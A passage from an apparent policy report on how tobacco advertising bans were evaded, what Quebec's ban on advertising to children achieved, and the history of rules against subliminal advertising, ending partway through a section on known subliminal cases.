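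Cardamom advertisements may promote tobacco indirectly, by promoting pan masala brands that in turn promote tobacco. Gupta et al. (2025) argue that pan masala advertisements indirectly promote tobacco brands, and they want India to permanently ban surrogate advertising. In 2012, Maharashtra cracked down on advertising for pan masala and gutkha, a similar mixture that contains tobacco, according to Mid-Day's *Gutkha advertising back in focus* (2026).

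Whether the regulator is right depends on what viewers think of when they hear the name Vimal. A fairly cheap survey could settle that by showing people the advertisement and asking which product it was for. An exception for merely using a brand name makes this harder, because surrogate advertising works through the brand name.

### Motor racing

Sponsorship puts a brand on television without a commercial. American cigarette companies spent $84 million on sports in 1988 and $128 million in 2000. That spending fell to zero in 2010, when a federal rule barred tobacco brands from sponsoring teams and sporting or cultural events.

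Formula One teams kept some of their tobacco money for longer. After European countries banned tobacco sponsorship, Ferrari, whose main sponsor was Philip Morris, replaced the Marlboro name on its cars with a block of red, white and black that looked like a barcode. Doctors complained that the design resembled a Marlboro pack. Ferrari denied that it was advertising, but removed it in May 2010.

In 2018 Ferrari's cars began carrying the words Mission Winnow, the name of a Philip Morris campaign about science and innovation that mentioned no cigarette brand. Australian regulators started looking into the campaign, and Ferrari raced without the name at the 2019 Australian Grand Prix.

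The barcode only worked on people who remembered the old Marlboro cars, so it would have become less useful as they stopped watching. Mission Winnow's effect on cigarette sales is less obvious. Philip Morris may have wanted it to improve the company's reputation with politicians and investors, which health officials also have reason to worry about. A law against showing a cigarette brand would have had trouble stopping either the barcode or Mission Winnow.

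### Influencers

On social media, a company can pay people to promote its products instead of buying ads from a publisher. In May 2019 Philip Morris suspended a worldwide social media campaign for IQOS, its heated tobacco device, after Reuters asked about the young people promoting the device, including a 21-year-old woman in Russia. The company's own marketing standards ruled out models under 25.

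WHO's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024) describe how tobacco influencer campaigns tend to work. Companies, or people acting for them, train influencers on which brands to promote, when to post and how to avoid looking staged. They also hold parties where guests post pictures with a given hashtag. The posts look like what the person would have shared anyway, and a viewer in another country has no way to learn about the contract.

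Tobacco companies can also promote a smoker's post without paying the smoker. In most countries, people are free to post pictures of their own cigarettes unprompted. A company can then pay the platform to show such a post to more people, and the smoker may not know. A law that restricts only posts whose authors were paid would not prevent this.

Official figures are of little help in showing how companies got around the bans. According to the FTC report, American cigarette companies have spent nothing on social media since 2009, although its table shows that one company reported some spending in 2020. The report also leaves out e-cigarettes. The largest manufacturers spent $859 million on advertising and promoting them in 2021, according to the CDC. Generation Without Tobacco's *United States* summarises a 2026 study by Levy, Travis and Cummings, who concluded that tobacco companies are creating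 more ways for people to become addicted to nicotine in order to maintain the number of dependent customers.

### What the treaty's definition covers

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty, counts as tobacco advertising and promotion any commercial message, "recommendation or action" whose "aim, effect or likely effect" is to promote tobacco products or their use, whether directly or indirectly. Its definition of sponsorship applies the same test to any form of contribution to an event, activity or person.

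Three parts of this wording make a ban harder to evade. A regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended, because a likely effect is enough. "Recommendation or action" also covers things that aren't conventional advertisements, such as payments to shops. "Indirectly" covers promotion through another product. Article 13 of the treaty requires countries to ban all such promotion unless their constitutions prevent it.

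The treaty's member countries explained the definition in guidelines in 2008. Colours or part of a logo can count as promotion, as can a name. Promoting a tobacco company counts even if no brand appears, and so does the company's publicity about its good works, including campaigns against youth smoking. The guidelines also warn against laws with closed lists of forbidden activities. A legislature can give examples, but it should make clear that they are only examples.

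In February 2024 the countries added guidelines on cross-border advertising and entertainment media. Think Global Health's *Advancing Global Tobacco Control* explains that tobacco promotion in 2008 commonly meant billboards, magazines and television, and that companies had since moved to the internet. The new guidelines' examples include influencers, boosted posts, campaign names like those on racing cars, and races broadcast around the world. Some countries' laws covered the tobacco sticks used in heating devices but not the devices, so companies advertised the devices. The main extension in the 2024 guidelines is to treat an advertisement for such a device as an advertisement for the tobacco.

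| Way around the ban | Does the treaty's wording cover it? | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving to another medium | Yes | Media that a national law forgot to list |
| Discounts, coupons and payments to shops | Yes | A low price with no offer attached |
| Colours and pack design | Yes | The brand name, which plain packs keep |
| Other goods under a tobacco brand | Yes, if people are likely to associate the two | Disputes over whether they do |
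| Campaign names on racing cars | Yes, as promotion of the company | Broadcasts from countries that allow them |
| Paid influencers | Yes | Payments that nobody discloses |
| Devices for heating tobacco | Yes, explicitly since 2024 | Laws that define only tobacco itself |
| E-cigarettes without tobacco | Generally no | Whatever national law permits |

On paper, then, the wording leaves few gaps. It exempts journalism, art and political comment unless the placement is paid (a later section covers films). It also leaves unclear whether a post by an unpaid enthusiast is "commercial".

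However, the treaty binds only its members, and the United States isn't one. Members also don't always copy the definition into their own law. India hasn't, and Tobacco Control Laws' *Key Terms* argues that India's tobacco law can't support a comprehensive ban without it. That is probably why Indian officials have had to fight surrogate advertising through cable rules, consumer guidelines and food safety law.

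### Who enforces the bans, and how well

By 2025, 68 countries with just over a quarter of the world's people had advertising bans that met WHO's best-practice standard, according to PAHO. That is four times as many countries as in the BMJ Group's count in the previous section, so WHO's standard is evidently easier to meet than a ban on everything the treaty lists. Nearly 140 countries or jurisdictions ban internet advertising, according to the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Draft decision and the proposed Specific Guidelines to Address Cross-Border Tobacco Advertising* (2024).

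These counts describe laws, and compliance is much harder to measure. WHO bases its compliance scores on the informed opinions of small panels of experts, who rate their own country from 0 to 10. The scores don't measure how many illegal advertisements ran in a given year.

American spending data are better evidence, though only for a few rules. Television spending fell to zero within a year of the ban, and billboard spending fell by 97% within two years of the settlement. Manufacturers gave away 11.1 billion cigarettes in 2002, 110 million in 2009 and 28,000 in 2022. Most of that drop came before a federal rule against free samples took effect in 2010, so the rule can't explain all of it. The companies report these data themselves, and some of the figures are wrong. The FTC later concluded that for several years some manufacturers had reported spending on branded merchandise that they never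 incurred. But billboards have to be seen to work, so the fall in billboard advertising is surely real.

Different countries assign monitoring to different bodies. In the United States, the FTC collects spending figures, and state attorneys general can enforce the settlement in court. In India, the broadcasting ministry, the consumer protection authority and state food regulators share the job. The treaty guidelines call for a single independent authority with the power to investigate and seize material, and for citizens and health groups to have the right to complain and sue.

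Under the guidelines, the tobacco company bears the main responsibility, but publishers, event organisers and celebrities would also break the law by taking part. A carrier is responsible if it knew or could have known about the advertisement. Websites that host other people's posts must remove tobacco advertising once someone tells them about it, and the 2024 text adds a duty to look for it. Search engines and internet providers have a weaker duty, which countries may limit to reasonable efforts. Any contract for illegal promotion should be void, so an influencer who posted and didn't get paid couldn't sue for the fee.

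Penalties vary a lot. The guidelines list fines, corrective advertising at the offender's expense, loss of a licence, and possibly prison for frequent or flagrant breaches. In the Vimal case, the head of the Maharashtra regulator, Tukaram Munde, said an unsatisfactory reply could at first bring a fine of up to 1 million rupees, a little over $10,000 (Dodmani, 2026, *Maharashtra FDA Chief Tukaram Munde Warns Of Action Over Surrogate, Misleading Ads*). Draft national rules from 2024 would have fined celebrities and influencers up to 5 million rupees (Storyboard18, 2024, *Celebs, Influencers will face Rs 50 Lakh fine*).

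Under the guidelines, a penalty should outweigh what the company could gain from the advertising. Most breaches go unpunished, so the fine has to be larger than the profit from a single campaign. If a company expects to be fined for one illegal campaign in ten, the fine has to be at least ten times the profit from each campaign to make breaking the law unprofitable.

Some companies may find a fine cheaper than compliance, but the evidence is mostly indirect because they have no reason to announce it. The Vimal case suggests how small a fine can be. About two years passed between the advertisement and the notices, and a fine of 1 million rupees spread over that time comes to about 1,400 rupees a day, or roughly $15. Three of India's most famous actors surely cost more than that. The regulator has threatened further action after the fine, and the actors may care more about bad publicity than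 about the money, but the fine alone could hardly deter anyone.

### Why some rules held and others leaked

The American bans on cigarette commercials and billboards held because anyone could see a breach and because the companies depended on others to show their advertisements. Broadcasters needed a government licence, so a television station had far more to lose from one illegal cigarette commercial than it could earn. Influencers have no licence to lose, and there are a great many of them.

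Exceptions also weakened the bans considerably, particularly where officials had to judge what a name or design meant to the public. India prohibited surrogate advertising but then allowed the use of a brand name. The United States banned the word "light" but not the colour that had come to mean the same thing. The American sponsorship rule covered any team or event a tobacco brand might sponsor, which left less room for dispute, and reported sponsorship spending stayed at zero.

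Companies can comply with a broad ban on visible advertising and still win the same customers in other ways. Tobacco billboards disappeared in the United States, but discounts grew. A legislature that cares about the outcome has to consider what companies will do with the money next, and it needs a way to find out. The treaty guidelines recommend that companies regularly disclose all their promotional spending, by brand and type, even in countries that believe their ban is complete. In the United States, the FTC's reports revealed $6.9 billion of discounts that nobody could have seen by looking at advertisements.

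## What did Quebec's ban on advertising to children achieve?

Quebec's ban removed most commercials aimed at children from the province's own television stations, and French-speaking families there probably bought less fast food because of it. Children still saw a lot of food advertising, and there is very little evidence that the ban made them thinner.

Since 30 April 1980, Quebec's Consumer Protection Act has prohibited commercial advertising directed at people under 13, whatever the product, whereas a tobacco ban covers one product, whoever sees the advertisement. The Office de la protection du consommateur, which enforces the Quebec ban, told legislators in its *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025) that it covers spring water as much as sugary drinks. The legislators of the 1970s reasoned that young children are credulous, struggle to tell fact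 from fiction and have no money of their own, so sellers should address the parents instead.

### Deciding who an advertisement is for

Section 248 of the Act contains the ban, and section 249 contains the test for applying it. A court or regulator must consider the context of the advertisement, and in particular:

- the nature and intended purpose of the goods;
- the manner of presenting the advertisement;
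- the time and place it is shown.

Section 249 also prevents advertisers from escaping the ban just by placing an ad in a newspaper or television slot meant for adults, or for adults and children together.

The Act defines an advertisement as a message intended to promote a good, a service or an organisation in Quebec, and the definition doesn't mention payment. Section 252 extends the ban to anyone who prepares, distributes, publishes or broadcasts the advertisement, so an agency or a television station can be liable along with the company whose product is advertised.

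No single factor settles a case. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), a guide for businesses, shows how they combine for a television commercial:

| Children's share of the audience | Product made for children (toys, some sweets) | Product with marked appeal to children (fast food, theme parks) | Product with no special appeal (cleaning products) |
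| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 15% | Banned | Banned if the design appeals to children | Banned if the design appeals to children |
| 15% or less | Banned if the design appeals to children | Banned if the design appeals to children | Allowed |

In four of the six cells, the result depends entirely on the commercial's design. The guide lists signs of a childish design, such as fantasy and adventure themes, animals, heroes, children's voices, catchy songs and cartoon animation. Someone still has to judge whether a commercial has enough of them to count as childish.

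One of the guide's invented examples shows how the test works. A dairy that sells strawberry-flavoured milk produces a colouring book with pictures of its products and discount coupons, marks it "for parents" and hands it out at a children's day camp. The advertisement is illegal despite the label, because strawberry milk appeals to children, colouring books are for children, and the people who receive this one are children. If the dairy had posted a plain leaflet with the same coupons to the parents, only the product would have appealed to children, and the leaflet would probably have been legal.

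The 15% figure is a rule of thumb. The guide allows the Office to treat a commercial in a very popular show as directed at children even if children make up only 10% of the audience, because such a show can still reach many of them. A show with a million viewers, 10% of them children, reaches 100,000 children, while a show with 100,000 viewers, 40% of them children, reaches 40,000.

The 15% threshold came from population figures. When the Office wrote its first guide in 1980, children aged 2 to 11 made up 14.5% of Quebec's population, so a 15% share of the audience meant that a programme attracted children at least in proportion to their numbers. The ratings grouped 12-year-olds with teenagers, so the audience figures missed the oldest children whom the ban protects.

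### What the ban leaves open

The regulations under the Act exempt three kinds of advertising to children from the ban: advertisements in children's magazines that are for sale and appear at least every three months, announcements of shows for children, and shop windows, displays, containers, wrapping and labels.

Exempt advertisements still can't use superlatives, compare products, suggest that owning a product gives a child an advantage over other children, or urge a child to buy it or to ask someone else to. Packaging and displays don't have to meet some of the other conditions, including the rules against cartoons and against characters children know from elsewhere. According to the guide, a cereal box covered in elves and princesses is therefore legal, but one that tells children to ask their mother for the most fun cereal in the world is not.

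The rules are stricter for sponsors of children's events. A sweet manufacturer that pays for face painting at a shopping centre may be named in a plainly worded sentence, but it may not show its logo or mascot, because the Office considers those advertisements in themselves.

These exemptions matter a great deal. Option consommateurs' *Advertising*, an article by a Quebec consumer group, says it can often feel as if the ban doesn't exist, given what companies may still do in shops and on packages. Governments that restricted tobacco advertising spent decades closing other channels before they restricted the pack. Quebec has always allowed advertising to children on packages, including the cereal boxes that many children see every morning.

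The ban also blocks messages that few people would object to. In 1984, McDonald's could not broadcast a commercial in Quebec in which its clown, Ronald McDonald, told children to wear seatbelts, because children knew and liked the character. The Office also rejected a yogurt campaign when the maker would not take its name off the containers. This happens because the law doesn't distinguish good products from bad, which spares the Office from making that judgement.

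### Complaints, guilty pleas and fines

The Office acts mainly on complaints. It ranks them by how serious the possible breach is, the company's record and how many people have complained, so a complaint may lead to no action. It usually starts with a reminder notice, which tells the company to comply and to report what it will do. It can then issue a notice of non-compliance, accept a voluntary undertaking, ask a court for an injunction, or prosecute. Notices of non-compliance stay on a public register for three years.

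A 2022 access-to-information request listed guilty pleas by the seven food and restaurant companies below. The Office de la protection du consommateur (2022) released the infraction notices for six of them but said it held none matching the description of the Maple Leaf case.

| Date | Company | Advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2009 | Saputo | Promotion of Igor muffins |
| February 2009 | General Mills | Website for Lucky Charms cereal |
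| May 2009 | Burger King | Toys given as premiums |
| July 2009 | McDonald's | Commercial during the film series Ciné-Cadeau |
| June 2012 | Maple Leaf | Television commercial for Top Dogs sausages |
| February 2015 | Kellogg | Rice Krispies colouring and crafts |
| October 2015 | Coca-Cola | Fanta sponsorship and placement in an amusement park |

Only two of the seven cases involved television commercials, the kind of advertising legislators mainly had in mind in 1978. Competitors, parents and a station's lawyers can easily notice a television commercial. The other five cases concerned promotions, toys, a website, colouring pages and a water game. In the Coca-Cola case, childlike characters at La Ronde, a Montreal park, were shown drinking Fanta, according to Coalition Poids' *Coca-Cola reconnue coupable de publicité aux enfants à La Ronde* (2015).

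Complaints from Coalition Poids, a Quebec group that campaigns on weight problems, led to at least two of these cases. The group complained about Maple Leaf in September 2010, and the company pleaded guilty 21 months later, as the group reported in *Publicité aux enfants* (2012). By then, children were no longer seeing the sausage commercial. The group complained about Coca-Cola in 2013 and waited until October 2015 for the outcome. A ban that depends on complaints needs someone to keep making them, and in Quebec that was often an organisation with its own reason to care about food advertising.

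The fines were small. Under the 2012 rules, a company faced a fine of $2,000 to $100,000 per count (in Canadian dollars), and twice that for a repeat offence. Press reports put Saputo's fine at $44,000, which is 22 times the minimum for one count. Saputo had annual sales of more than $5 billion, so the fine equalled about five minutes of sales.

By comparison, the retail chain Canadian Tire had to pay $1.3 million for false advertising in a case unrelated to children. Mondaq's *Quebec's Office of Consumer Protection Fines Canadian Tire* describes that prosecution as a departure from the Office's usual warnings and smaller penalties. Recent enforcement of the children's ban fits the usual pattern. The Office de la protection du consommateur (2023) released 24 reminder notices and one infraction notice that it had sent under sections 248 and 249 between May 2020 and May 2023, or about one every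 six weeks. When asked about teaching materials that the Montreal Canadiens hockey club had distributed, the Office also released an undertaking by the team.

Quebec raised its maximum penalties on 5 January 2025. A company can now be fined up to $175,000 and, in some situations, up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, which would be $250 million for a company with $5 billion in sales. It is unclear whether the Office would ever seek that much in a case about something like a colouring book. The Office can also now impose penalties without going to court, but only for objectively observable breaches. That power is better suited to a missing price label than to a dispute about whether a character such as an elf appeals to children.

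Consumers can also sue. In a class action described in the *Originating Application* (2019), a father, Antonio Bramante, argued that the displays of Happy Meal toys in McDonald's restaurants were advertising directed at children. He wanted to represent everyone who had bought a toy or Happy Meal in Quebec during such a campaign since November 2013, but the judge authorised the action only for people who bought one for a child under 13 who was in the restaurant at the time. McDonald's denied that the displays were illegal, and the exemption for displays gave it a possible defence. Still, a company that loses a class action may have to pay a very large number of customers, and the total can be far more than the fines of that period.

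### Websites, influencers and chatbots

The ban does not specify a medium. Larose (2013) explains in *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky* that legislators drafted it with television and print in mind but that it applies equally to new media. The guilty plea over the Lucky Charms website is one example, and the guide gives another, an online game in which children play an elf who gains energy with every mouthful of cereal.

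In its 2025 brief, the Office extends this reasoning to influencers. Anyone who receives money or free products for promoting something is an advertiser under the Act and must not direct the promotion at children. An unpaid influencer's post may also be an advertisement if it encourages people to buy, because the Act defines advertising by its purpose. Quebec's wording therefore avoids one of the problems with tobacco influencers, which is that outsiders can't see their contracts.

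The Office is less confident about proving violations online. People in the same region who watch the same television programme generally see the same commercials, but two people who open the same web page at the same moment may see different advertisements, because companies choose them to fit each visitor's profile. An inspector may therefore never see the advertisement a child saw. The Office also expects difficulty getting evidence from foreign companies that don't cooperate, although it can prosecute those with a "real and substantial connection" to Quebec. Publishing an advertisement aimed partly at Quebecers can be enough to create that connection.

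The president of the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, argued that, in the same spirit as the 1980 ban, companies should not be able to use minors' personal information for targeted advertising or commercial profiling. Such a rule would be easier to apply than the ban in one respect, since an inspector could check what data a company uses without judging whether each advertisement is aimed at children. It would also protect teenagers, whom the ban doesn't cover.

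The brief mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as one reason businesses have moved online, and doesn't discuss chatbots. But because the Office reads the Act as covering new media as they appear, the law presumably treats an advertisement in a chatbot like one on a website. The third part of the test would be hard to apply. Researchers can survey the audience of a television programme, but a conversation usually has one participant, so the share of children is either zero or 100%. The operator may not know which, because a ten-year-old using a parent's account, or no account, looks like an adult.

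### Where the advertising money went

*The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children* (1985), by the Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children, gives the most detailed account of the ban's early effects. It draws partly on Association of Canadian Advertisers figures for 11 large advertisers before and after the ban. These figures seem to cover only television.

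| $ million | Quebec 1978 | Quebec 1983 | Rest of Canada 1978 | Rest of Canada 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising aimed at children | 1.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| Advertising aimed at adults and others | 6.6 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 51.6 |

These companies' spending on advertising aimed at children fell to zero in Quebec while it tripled in the rest of Canada. So companies clearly obeyed the law on television.

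The table also allows a rough test of whether companies simply redirected their advertising to parents. If their Quebec budgets had grown as fast as those in the rest of Canada, they would have spent about $5.9 million on children's advertising there in 1983 and $15.8 million on other advertising. They actually spent nothing on children's advertising and $16.8 million on other advertising. Only about $1 million of the missing $5.9 million, or a sixth, seems to have gone into commercials for adults. The true share was probably higher, because Quebec's advertising market was also losing ground to the rest of Canada for other reasons, so companies would probably have spent less than $15.8 million on other advertising without the ban.

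American cigarette companies, by contrast, replaced about two thirds of their lost broadcast spending in the first year of the 1971 ban. The comparison is rough, because the committee also found that some companies in Quebec moved into newspapers, magazines, billboards and shop promotions, which the table would not include. But there is good reason to expect less substitution in Quebec, because advertising toys to parents costs more, requiring prime-time slots and more elaborate commercials, and advertisers say it works much less well.

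It is hard to say how much less well the advertising worked. A Montreal producer who made commercials for the toy company Irwin Toys told the committee that the company's costs had risen sixfold and the effectiveness of its commercials had fallen tenfold. Irwin was challenging the ban in court at the time (the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 1989), and both the company and its producer had an interest in making the ban's effects look as bad as possible. The producer's count of commercials for Irwin, which fell from 100 in 1979 to 32 in 1984, is more believable.

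The ban also gave private stations in Montreal less reason to make or show children's programmes, and their weekly hours of such programmes fell from 30.5 in 1979 to 15.5 in 1983. In Toronto, which had no ban, the total hours on all stations rose by 19% over the same period. However, a study by the federal Department of Communications points to a smaller effect. From 1977 to 1983, children's programming fell by 39% and 45% on the two private Montreal stations, but it also fell by 28% on the private Toronto station CFTO. If CFTO is a fair comparison, the ban accounts for 11 to 17 percentage points of the fall in Montreal.

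The stations filled the gap with family programmes, which brought in more advertising revenue. The committee concluded that private broadcasters had suffered no real loss overall. Public television, which carried no advertising in its children's programmes, became the main source of new ones. The ban reduced total advertising spending by an estimated $8.2 million, a little over 1% of the Quebec market. The committee recommended keeping the law.

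### Why language matters

A simple comparison of Quebec with Ontario can't show what the ban did, because the provinces also differ in diet, income, family size, restaurants and much else. But the ban didn't apply to American television stations, which carried many commercials for toys and cereals. Children in Montreal could watch these stations if they understood English.

French-speaking and English-speaking children in Montreal lived under the same law and shopped in the same stores, but the law shielded French-speaking children far better because they watched less American television. This gave researchers something close to an experiment. American stations' share of all Montreal children's viewing rose from 9% in 1979 to 20% in 1983. Among French-speaking children, it was 9% in 1983 and 6% in 1984. French-speaking children watched about 17.7 hours of television a week in 1983, so roughly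 an hour and a half of that came from American stations.

When broadcasters and advertisers argued that the law was futile because American commercials still reached Quebec homes, they were largely right about English-speaking children but mostly wrong about French-speaking children, who were the great majority.

Marvin Goldberg used this difference in a 1990 study that compared French- and English-speaking children in Montreal and measured how much American children's television they watched. English-speaking children watched more of it, recognised more of the toys on the market and reported having more children's cereals at home. In both groups, children who watched more American children's television had more of these cereals at home, so differences between French and English breakfast habits are less likely to be the only explanation.

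The study has two weaknesses. Children who love sugary cereal might also love American cartoons, in which case watching television wasn't why they had the cereal. And toy recognition shows that children knew about the products, not that they bought them.

Sales figures from the advertisers' association also complicate the cereal result. Sales of presweetened cereals per person rose by 17% in Quebec from 1979 to 1983, while the Canadian figure fell by 1%. The advertisers couldn't explain the rise, which is the opposite of what an effective ban would be expected to produce. Both findings can be true, since French-speaking families may have started from a low level and still have been buying less cereal after the rise. Sales of powdered soft drinks fell by 13% in Quebec and rose by 4% in Canada. For chocolate bars and children's pasta, the association gave only 1983 figures, which show Quebecers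 buying 35% and 47% less than Canadians overall. Without earlier figures, these differences can't be credited to the ban, because Quebecers may have bought less before it too.

### Fast food

The best-known study of the ban is by Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011), who used surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. They compared households by language, province and whether they included children, a method economists call a triple difference. The following example illustrates the method with invented percentages of households that buy fast food in a given week.

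| Household | With children | Without children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French-speaking, Quebec | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| English-speaking, Quebec | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| French-speaking, Ontario | 43 | 31 | 12 |
| English-speaking, Ontario | 45 | 32 | 13 |

In both Quebec and Ontario, families with children are more likely to buy fast food than families without. In Quebec, this gap is 6 percentage points smaller among French speakers than among English speakers. In Ontario, which has no ban, it is 1 point smaller, which might reflect a general difference between French- and English-speaking parents. That leaves 5 points that the ban could explain. If it does, 41% of French-speaking Quebec families with children would have bought fast food without the ban, instead of 36%, a reduction of about 12%.

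The real study used a more elaborate model and found that families were 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Families that did buy it spent about as much as before. That pattern makes sense if families often go to a restaurant because their children ask, but how much they spend there depends on everyone's appetite.

The method removes the effects of anything shared by all Quebec households, all French speakers or all families with children. It also removes the effects of tastes particular to French-speaking Quebecers, as long as those without children share them. It can't remove the effects of something that applies only to French-speaking Quebec families with children, such as a local tradition of family meals at home. The study has no data from before 1980, so it can't show whether the difference existed before the ban. This is the main reason to treat 13% as a reasonable estimate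 and not as a settled fact.

A bias in the opposite direction would make the ban look weaker than it was. French-speaking families in Ontario probably watched some television from Quebec, so the ban may have partly protected the comparison group too. English-speaking families in Quebec also saw fewer commercials on local stations.

Dhar and Baylis also estimated that the ban reduced spending on fast food by US$88 million a year. Quebec had about 913,000 children under 12 in 1983, so the reduction was about $96 per child per year. If that was 13% of what families would otherwise have spent, they would have spent about $740 a year per child, or about $28 a week for a family with two children. That looks high for the 1980s, unless Dhar and Baylis used a later year's prices, so the dollar figure is less reliable than the finding that spending fell.

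Even so, 13% is larger than the 5 to 7% that economists attribute to comprehensive tobacco bans. A trip to a burger restaurant is easier to skip than a cigarette, and children don't ask for the toy if they have never seen the commercial.

### What children in Quebec still see

Monique Potvin Kent, Lise Dubois and Alissa Wanless examined what advertising remained on television about 30 years after the ban began. They had 428 children aged 10 to 12 keep television diaries for a week, recorded 32 stations from 6 a.m. to midnight, and analysed 90 hours of the programmes the children liked best. The children were English speakers in Ontario and both English and French speakers in Quebec.

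In their 2011 paper, the researchers concluded that the ban did not appear to limit how much food advertising children of this age saw. But the commercials in French-speaking children's favourite programmes promoted a different mix of foods and used different techniques from those in English-speaking children's favourites. A second paper, in 2012, compared the nutritional quality of the products in 429 food and drink advertisements. The products French-speaking children saw advertised contained less sugar but more fat than those the two English-speaking groups saw. A somewhat smaller share of them counted as less healthy, and the paper described them as only marginally healthier.

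These results don't contradict the fast-food study. The law prohibits advertising directed at children, but most of what children watch isn't made specifically for them. In 1982, children's programmes made up 31% of French-speaking Montreal children's viewing, and programmes for all ages made up 55%. A restaurant can legally advertise a cheap family dinner to parents during a singing contest that children are also watching. The ban removes the cartoons, toys and songs from commercials, which probably work best on small children. It protects twelve-year-olds much less, because they can follow commercials made for adults.

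A newer study, *Examining differences in exposure to digital marketing of unhealthy foods*, compared what children and adolescents in Ontario and Quebec reported seeing online. Quebec children reported less exposure than Ontario children, although children in both provinces often saw such marketing, especially for fast food. The paper suggests that the ban may be helping to shield Quebec children.

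The ban may be why Quebec's children reported seeing less advertising online, but adolescents also reported seeing less in some cases, and the ban doesn't protect anyone over 12. Either the advertising that companies drop because of the ban would also have reached children's older brothers and sisters, or companies advertise less in French online and the ban has little to do with it. Self-reports are also a problem because children have to recognise a post as advertising before they can report it, and they are worst at recognising disguised advertising. Recording what appears on children's phones would give a better answer.

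### Can the ban explain obesity rates?

Quebec's relatively low rate of childhood obesity doesn't show that the ban works, though campaigners often connect the two. Coalition Poids has argued that the obesity epidemic makes the ban more important, which is a fair reason to support it.

When Statistics Canada weighed and measured children in 2004, it found that 26% of those aged 2 to 17 were overweight or obese. The rate was 23% in Quebec and 22% in Alberta, which has no ban on advertising to children. Something other than a ban must explain Alberta's low rate, and it might well explain Quebec's too. *Advertising expenditures on child-targeted food and beverage products in two policy environments* reports that obesity among Canadian children has declined over the past two decades. Most of those children live in provinces without a ban.

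The ban's effect on diet was probably small, which is another reason for doubt. If the US$88 million figure is right and a dollar of fast food buys about 200 calories, the ban would remove 17.6 billion calories a year. That is about 53 a day for each child under 12, or roughly a small apple. However, parents and teenagers would have eaten a good part of that food, and children who skip a fast-food meal still eat something else. The net change for an average child is probably well under 53 calories a day and could be close to zero. The change might still matter for children who ate fast food several times a week.

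A better test would compare the weights of French- and English-speaking children in Quebec and Ontario before and after 1980, as Dhar and Baylis did for restaurant spending. The provincial averages that campaigners cite combine French- and English-speaking children, who grew up with quite different amounts of advertising.

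## What did the rules against subliminal advertising achieve?

The rules against subliminal advertising probably prevented very little of it, because little existed. Broadcasters and governments adopted them after a market researcher made a claim that turned out to be false, and only a few breaches have come to light since. The idea survives in the European Union's AI Act, which bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques in AI systems, but only if they are likely to cause significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't cover most paid mentions in chatbots.

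Unlike the tobacco bans and Quebec's ban, a rule against subliminal techniques lets a company advertise anything to anyone, as long as people can consciously perceive the message.

### Vicary's cinema

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, called a press conference in New York to describe an experiment in a cinema. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) reports that Vicary claimed to have flashed the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Films run at 24 frames a second, so each flash would have lasted less than a hundredth as long as a frame.

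Vicary said that sales had risen sharply. B&T, an Australian advertising magazine, gives the increases as 18.1% for popcorn and 57.7% for Coca-Cola, though most accounts reverse the two figures. Vicary expected the public to be pleased, because invisible flashes could replace annoying commercials.

Subliminal advertising alarmed people. Vance Packard's best seller *The Hidden Persuaders* had already made Americans uneasy about psychologists working in advertising. The trade magazine Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* then reported that one television station had been experimenting with the technique for two months and that two radio stations had tried an audio version. Lawmakers worried about the technique's use in politics.

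Other people's tests of subliminal advertising showed no clear effect. The Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "Phone now" at its viewers, and nobody phoned. In Indianapolis, researchers ran subliminal messages for a food product on television for a week, and sales rose by 1%, which could easily be chance. In a week of ordinary commercials, sales rose by 282%.

The American networks and their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, banned subliminal advertising in June 1958. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* suggests that the advertising industry found the technique easy to denounce because it evidently didn't work. Britain and Australia also banned it, and according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, none of them waited to see whether Vicary was right. In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that the invention was a "gimmick"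 and that the data were "too small to be meaningful". By most accounts there had been no real experiment. The admission got much less attention than the original claim, and the bans stayed in place.

### What the rules forbid

After viewers complained about a television commercial for the board game Hūsker Dū? that flashed the words "Get it" on the screen, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, issued a public notice on 24 January 1974. It declared that subliminal broadcasts were against the public interest and meant to deceive, whether or not they worked. The FCC never turned this into a detailed rule. The entry in the federal regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*, only refers readers to the notice and a 1977 information bulletin.

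Australia's commercial television code was more specific. Crikey's *Back to the 50s* (2008) quotes clause 1.8.4, which prohibited any technique that attempts to convey information by "transmitting messages below or near the threshold of normal awareness". The rule in the EU's directive on audiovisual media, "audiovisual commercial communications shall not use subliminal techniques", is much shorter and leaves the key term undefined.

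British broadcasting law is the broadest of the four. The Communications Act 2003 bans techniques that exploit the possibility of influencing people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". Read literally, the ban does not depend on how long an image stays on the screen.

The Australian clause applies to attempts and the American notice to intentions, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the message sold anything, as under the tobacco treaty. The rules were therefore usable even though subliminal advertising may not work.

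### The few known cases

In 2000 the Republican National Committee ran a television advertisement against Al Gore's prescription drug plan. As the word "bureaucrats" appeared, its last four letters, "RATS", filled the screen for one frame, about a thirtieth of a second. A viewer noticed, and two Democratic senators complained to the FCC. The advertisement's maker denied any subliminal intent. The FCC wrote to the stations that had carried it and closed the matter in 2001 without penalising anyone.

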